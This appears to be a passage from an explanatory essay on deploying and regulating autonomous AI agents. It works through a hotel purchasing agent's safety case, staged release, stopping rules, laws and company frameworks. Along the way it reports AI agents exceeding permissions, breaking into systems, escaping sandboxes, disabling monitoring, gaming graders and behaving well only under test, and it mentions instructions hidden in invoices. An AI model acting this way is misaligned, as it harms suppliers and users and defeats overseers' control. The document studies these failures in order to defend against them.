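The company sets specific limits for each agent, because an instruction to buy what the hotel needs would not restrict how the agent does it. Each agent may pay 200 approved suppliers, up to $500 at a time and $20,000 in a run. It may connect to those suppliers' websites and the hotel's email, but it may not open accounts or start other agents. Its access expires after 28 days. The bank and the network equipment enforce as many of these limits as they can, because an agent can lose track of an instruction. At one action a minute, an agent could still take 40,320 actions in a 28-day run.

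If all 500 agents shared a fault, they could spend at most $10 million in a run. Their budgets don't limit the damage they could do through network access, for example by breaking into a supplier's computers.

The company then looks for hazards by asking how an agent could misuse each kind of access if it were confused, had a wrong goal or believed a lie. It draws some of the answers from past incidents.

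| Source of risk | Possible failure | Similar case | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Spends money it has no right to | An OpenAI agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it | The bank accepts payments only to approved suppliers |
| Network | Breaks into a supplier's system to get a price | An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | Connections only to listed sites, with an alarm on each blocked attempt |
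| Four weeks of work | Loses a rule when it condenses its history | Goal drift in long runs | Software repeats the rules before each payment |
| 500 copies | The agents plan something forbidden together | The message board used before the attack on Hugging Face | No storage that the copies share |

Other hazards have to come from imagination. For example, a fraudster might hide instructions to the agent in an invoice.

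Next, the company decides how often it can accept each kind of failure. A few wrong orders a week would be a nuisance. The company might tolerate at most one break-in a year across all the hotels, which together start 6,500 runs a year. For failures that could kill guests, removing the agent's access is simpler than choosing a rate. The agent can book an engineer to inspect a fire alarm, but it cannot switch one off.

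There is no agreed tolerable risk of global catastrophe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used an annual risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most an industry may impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with a departing colleague that AI could kill everyone, and that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years. That is about 1% a year, or 100 times the British limit. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but if it were roughly right, no ordinary safety regulator would approve the activity.

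### Building the safety case

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to argue from evidence that its platform is safe enough, not just show that it followed a list of rules. This approach suits new technology because nobody yet knows which rules would make it safe.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe to deploy. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system wouldn't try to cause one. Once AI systems are more capable than people, the developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust.

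It is getting harder for companies to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by setting an upper bound on their risk. A model that fails a hard test probably can't do anything harder, but one that passes the hardest test available could be almost any amount more capable than the test requires. The hotel agent runs on a model that can already hack, so the company has to argue that the agent rarely tries to and that the network would stop it if it did.

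Testing whole runs can't establish the limit of one break-in a year. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 19,500 clean runs, which would take 500 copies three years. It can test the two claims separately instead. If no agent attempts a break-in during 300 four-week test runs, the company can be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than 1% of runs. If testers try 300 times to get past the network controls and always fail, it can say the same about the controls. Together these give

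6,500 runs × 1% × 1% = 0.65 break-ins a year

which is within the limit.

The calculation assumes that an agent makes only one attempt per run, but OpenAI's long-running model searched for a way out for an hour. An agent that made 200 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would get through in 87% of runs, and the company could expect up to 56 break-ins a year. Even three attempts per run would give 1.9 a year. The argument holds only if the system stops a run at the first blocked attempt, and the company has to show that it does. The company also needs a reason to think that the agents' good behaviour in the test runs wasn't merely a result of recognising them as tests.

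The people who write a safety case usually want the product released, which is the main reason for an outside review. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. Those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

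Reviewers of the hotel agent would need records of every test run, including the failures, and freedom to attack the controls and publish the results. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and seven agreed questions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive, has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators with this access would be much more likely to notice a warning like the ones OpenAI missed, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

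### Stages and stopping rules

Even a good safety case contains mistakes, so the company gives the agents access in stages.

| Stage | Copies | Longest run | Spending limit per run | Most they could spend in one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation suppliers | 300 | 4 weeks | No real money | $0 |
| Head office, a person approves each payment | 20 | 1 week | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Head office, no approval | 20 | 4 weeks | $5,000 | $100,000 |
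| Volunteer hotels | 50 | 4 weeks | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| All hotels | 500 | 4 weeks | $20,000 | $10 million |

If each copy completes one run per stage, a fault that appears in one in 50 four-week runs, and only with real suppliers, has a 33% chance of appearing in the third stage and a 76% chance of appearing by the end of the fourth. The company would probably discover that fault while at most $500,000 was at risk, but it would probably miss a fault that appears in one in 5,000 runs until all the hotels were using the agent. Staging also gives little protection against an agent that behaves harmlessly until a date by which people will have deployed it, a possibility Osogami (2025) notes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*.

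Staged release works only if a developer can return to an earlier stage when a later one goes wrong. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained network, can't do this because it can't withdraw them.

The company should also decide before release what will trigger a halt, because people find reasons to continue once work is under way, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026. For the hotels, one blocked connection attempt could stop the agent that made it, and similar attempts at two hotels within a week could stop all 500 agents. A gap in the monitoring records should also count as an alarm, since some agents have switched monitoring off.

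Any engineer on duty should be able to stop all the agents without asking permission, but restarting them should require the agreement of the head of safety and an outside reviewer. Stopping too late may do much more harm than the few late deliveries caused by stopping too early. The halt can't depend on the agents' cooperation, so the bank has to block the cards and the network has to close the connections. Staff should practise the procedure, and they need a list of unfinished orders so that a halt doesn't leave a hotel without heating oil.

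Too many false alarms would make people ignore the rules. If 1% of runs triggered a false alarm, the company would have about 65 a year, which it could tolerate if each stopped only one agent. OpenAI made the monitor for its long-running model deliberately cautious at first, then reduced needless interruptions. When that monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. In a hotel, the user would be a manager waiting for a delivery, so somebody else should make that decision.

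All of these steps should come before a developer first uses an agent internally, because internal use is a form of deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. A developer's network also contains things that would be especially useful to a dangerous agent, such as the weights of unreleased models and thousands of powerful computers.

### What the law requires

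The hotel company would do most of this voluntarily, because the main laws on advanced AI apply to the companies that develop models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest ones cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

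training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word-pieces of training data

For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four specified risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model can plan over long horizons or evade oversight. They must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The developer first decides whether to go ahead, but since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to restrict or recall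 a model and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would exclude Llama 3.1. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on new models when releasing them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

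SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others, but it also covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally evades oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report some cases of a model deceiving it to defeat monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. SB 53 gives no state official the power to stop a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the largest companies.

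The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

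### What the companies have promised

Most of the detailed rules are in the companies' own safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests for them, and ties the results to decisions about development or release. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

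| Framework | Autonomy and loss of control | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Requires safeguards for models that could speed up AI research; lists long-range autonomy only as a subject for study | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Has thresholds for automating AI research, and exploratory ones for reasoning that could let a model undermine human control | An internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate |
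| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Has thresholds for automating research, and for trusted systems with enough access to commit serious sabotage | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, who answer to the board |

In these versions, only people inside the company could stop a release. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also treated long-range autonomy less strictly than hacking or biological weapons, although OpenAI's agents caused trouble during long autonomous runs a year later. The framework covered important agents that OpenAI used only internally, and DeepMind's framework extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments.

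The promises depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, but dropped this as a unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused, less careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI says in *Our principles* that it expects to need periods of work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. A framework that one company can rewrite alone does little to guarantee such a period.

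### Proposals to ban or limit agents

Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because they think testing can't show that such an agent is safe. They would also strictly control the resources needed to build one. A regulator would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. The decision would therefore come before training, when there is no agent yet that could deceive anyone. But the rule would also block some harmless agents, and Cohen and colleagues don't specify the resource threshold.

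Osogami, an IBM researcher, says the only specific measure of resources that Cohen and colleagues suggest is training computation, which he considers inadequate for agents. Much of an agent's ability now comes from computation it does while working, such as searching through many possible plans. Regulators would find this computation hard to measure because agents can save results for later, share them with one another, or keep learning after release. Running many copies also increases the chance that one of them finds a harmful loophole.

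Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. In the simplest version of the rule, if people know from experience that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have a very low risk, they can treat sequences of up to T actions as low-risk and allow them. A regulator can count actions without judging the state of the world after each one or knowing how the developer trained the agent.

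If regulators had started by allowing the hotel agents 1,000 actions and extended the limit by 10% a month, reaching the full 40,320 would have taken more than three years. Each extension would need new evidence, because the rule moves from "very low" risk to "low". A regulator would also have to define an action carefully, because writing a program may count as one action even if the program then places a thousand orders. Agents can also join short runs into a long one by leaving notes, as OpenAI's agents did. Limiting the length of runs would therefore require limits on programs and memory too.

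In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman write that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox.

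As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because tying the first limit to monitoring gives outsiders something to test. But if the same companies set the limits and decide when to loosen them, the proposal adds little to the existing frameworks.

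Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors without people), and a slower pace of progress at the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as also wanting to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and to let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Liability gives companies a reason to take care even where no rule exists, but it is a weak deterrent against the largest harms because no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

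### How to measure what a limit limits

Any limit on capability needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words))

Here p is the probability the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The negative sum, averaged over the words, is the model's loss, which in this case is ln 8, or 2.08. If the model improved to one in six, its loss would fall to 1.79. A lower loss generally means a more capable model.

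Perplexity would reveal improvements from more efficient training, which a count of training operations misses. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ training operations today would need a tenth as many in a little over three years and could fall below an unchanged limit.

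Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but objects that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

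The last objection is especially important for planning agents because a company at the perplexity limit could still use reinforcement learning to make its agents more persistent and better at long tasks. OpenAI's o3 appears to have become more inclined to do what its grader rewarded during this kind of training. A limit meant to keep models under control could therefore push companies toward the training most likely to produce agents that are hard to control. Goodhart's law applies here too, because the companies would be optimizing against a proxy, perplexity.

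Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models with published weights, the scores of models at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best models (95% interval 35% to 75%), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

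A limit could combine loss with tests of finished agents, but those tests also have problems. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Such commitments take effect when a model reaches certain thresholds, and Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research that they depend on accurate evaluations, which were not on track to play this role. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, the safeguards arrive late, and if it overestimates them, people lose something useful for no gain in safety.

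### Enforcement, lost benefits and concentrated power

A country can inspect data centres on its own territory, but it can't stop a rival from training a dangerous agent elsewhere. Amodei rejects a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants American export controls on chips to continue alongside cooperation with China on safety, and believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

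In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that slowing down in the United States alone would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Lifland and Dario Amodei both accept that a limit binding only the most careful country would not last long. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI, which nobody can measure yet.

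Delay also has victims. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. One can state the trade-off as an inequality. If a delay costs people benefits worth B and lowers the probability of a catastrophe worth L by Δp, it is worthwhile when

Δp · L > B

If the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as losing the benefits, the delay must lower its probability by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. The delay is much harder to justify if other developers continue, because it then lowers the probability very little. Banning one kind of agent also gives up less than a general pause, as long as narrower systems can provide most of the benefits.

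Rules could also concentrate power in the companies that can afford to follow them. Trent argues that Amodei's call to slow the frontier "functions like a moat" for the leading companies. Altman warned in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people might come to control AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears*, 2026). The leading companies' commercial motive is a good reason not to let them write the limits, though it doesn't show that the safety argument is wrong. California's revenue threshold reduces the burden on small developers. A ban that applied to everyone would be fairer between companies, but whoever enforced it would need extensive powers to inspect data centres, and a government that exempted its own agents would gain an enormous advantage.

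### Preparing for oversight to fail

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the debate over slowing AI gives too little attention to everything outside the AI companies. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. If so, one company's release decision can't protect people from an agent that a less careful company releases. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider societal resilience the most neglected.

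Resilience against the hotel agents would mean that suppliers could detect an intrusion themselves, banks could reverse payments, and staff could order food by telephone for a week. These defences work whether the cause is a wrong goal, a confused agent or a human criminal, and nobody has to recognise a dangerous model in advance. Hugging Face, for example, cut off the agents that attacked it before OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

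Some institutions are better prepared than others. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. Money is available for this work, as the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

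Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also think institutions need serious reform to keep doing their jobs. A hospital that could return to paper records for a month would be safer if its AI systems failed, and could adopt them with less worry.

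Resilience works best against failures that leave people able to respond. It would limit the damage if the hotel agents all stopped at once, and it would have helped in every known incident of 2026. It would help much less against an agent that could take over the banks, networks and power supplies that people would use to recover. For such an agent, the important decision is whether to build it or give it access at all.
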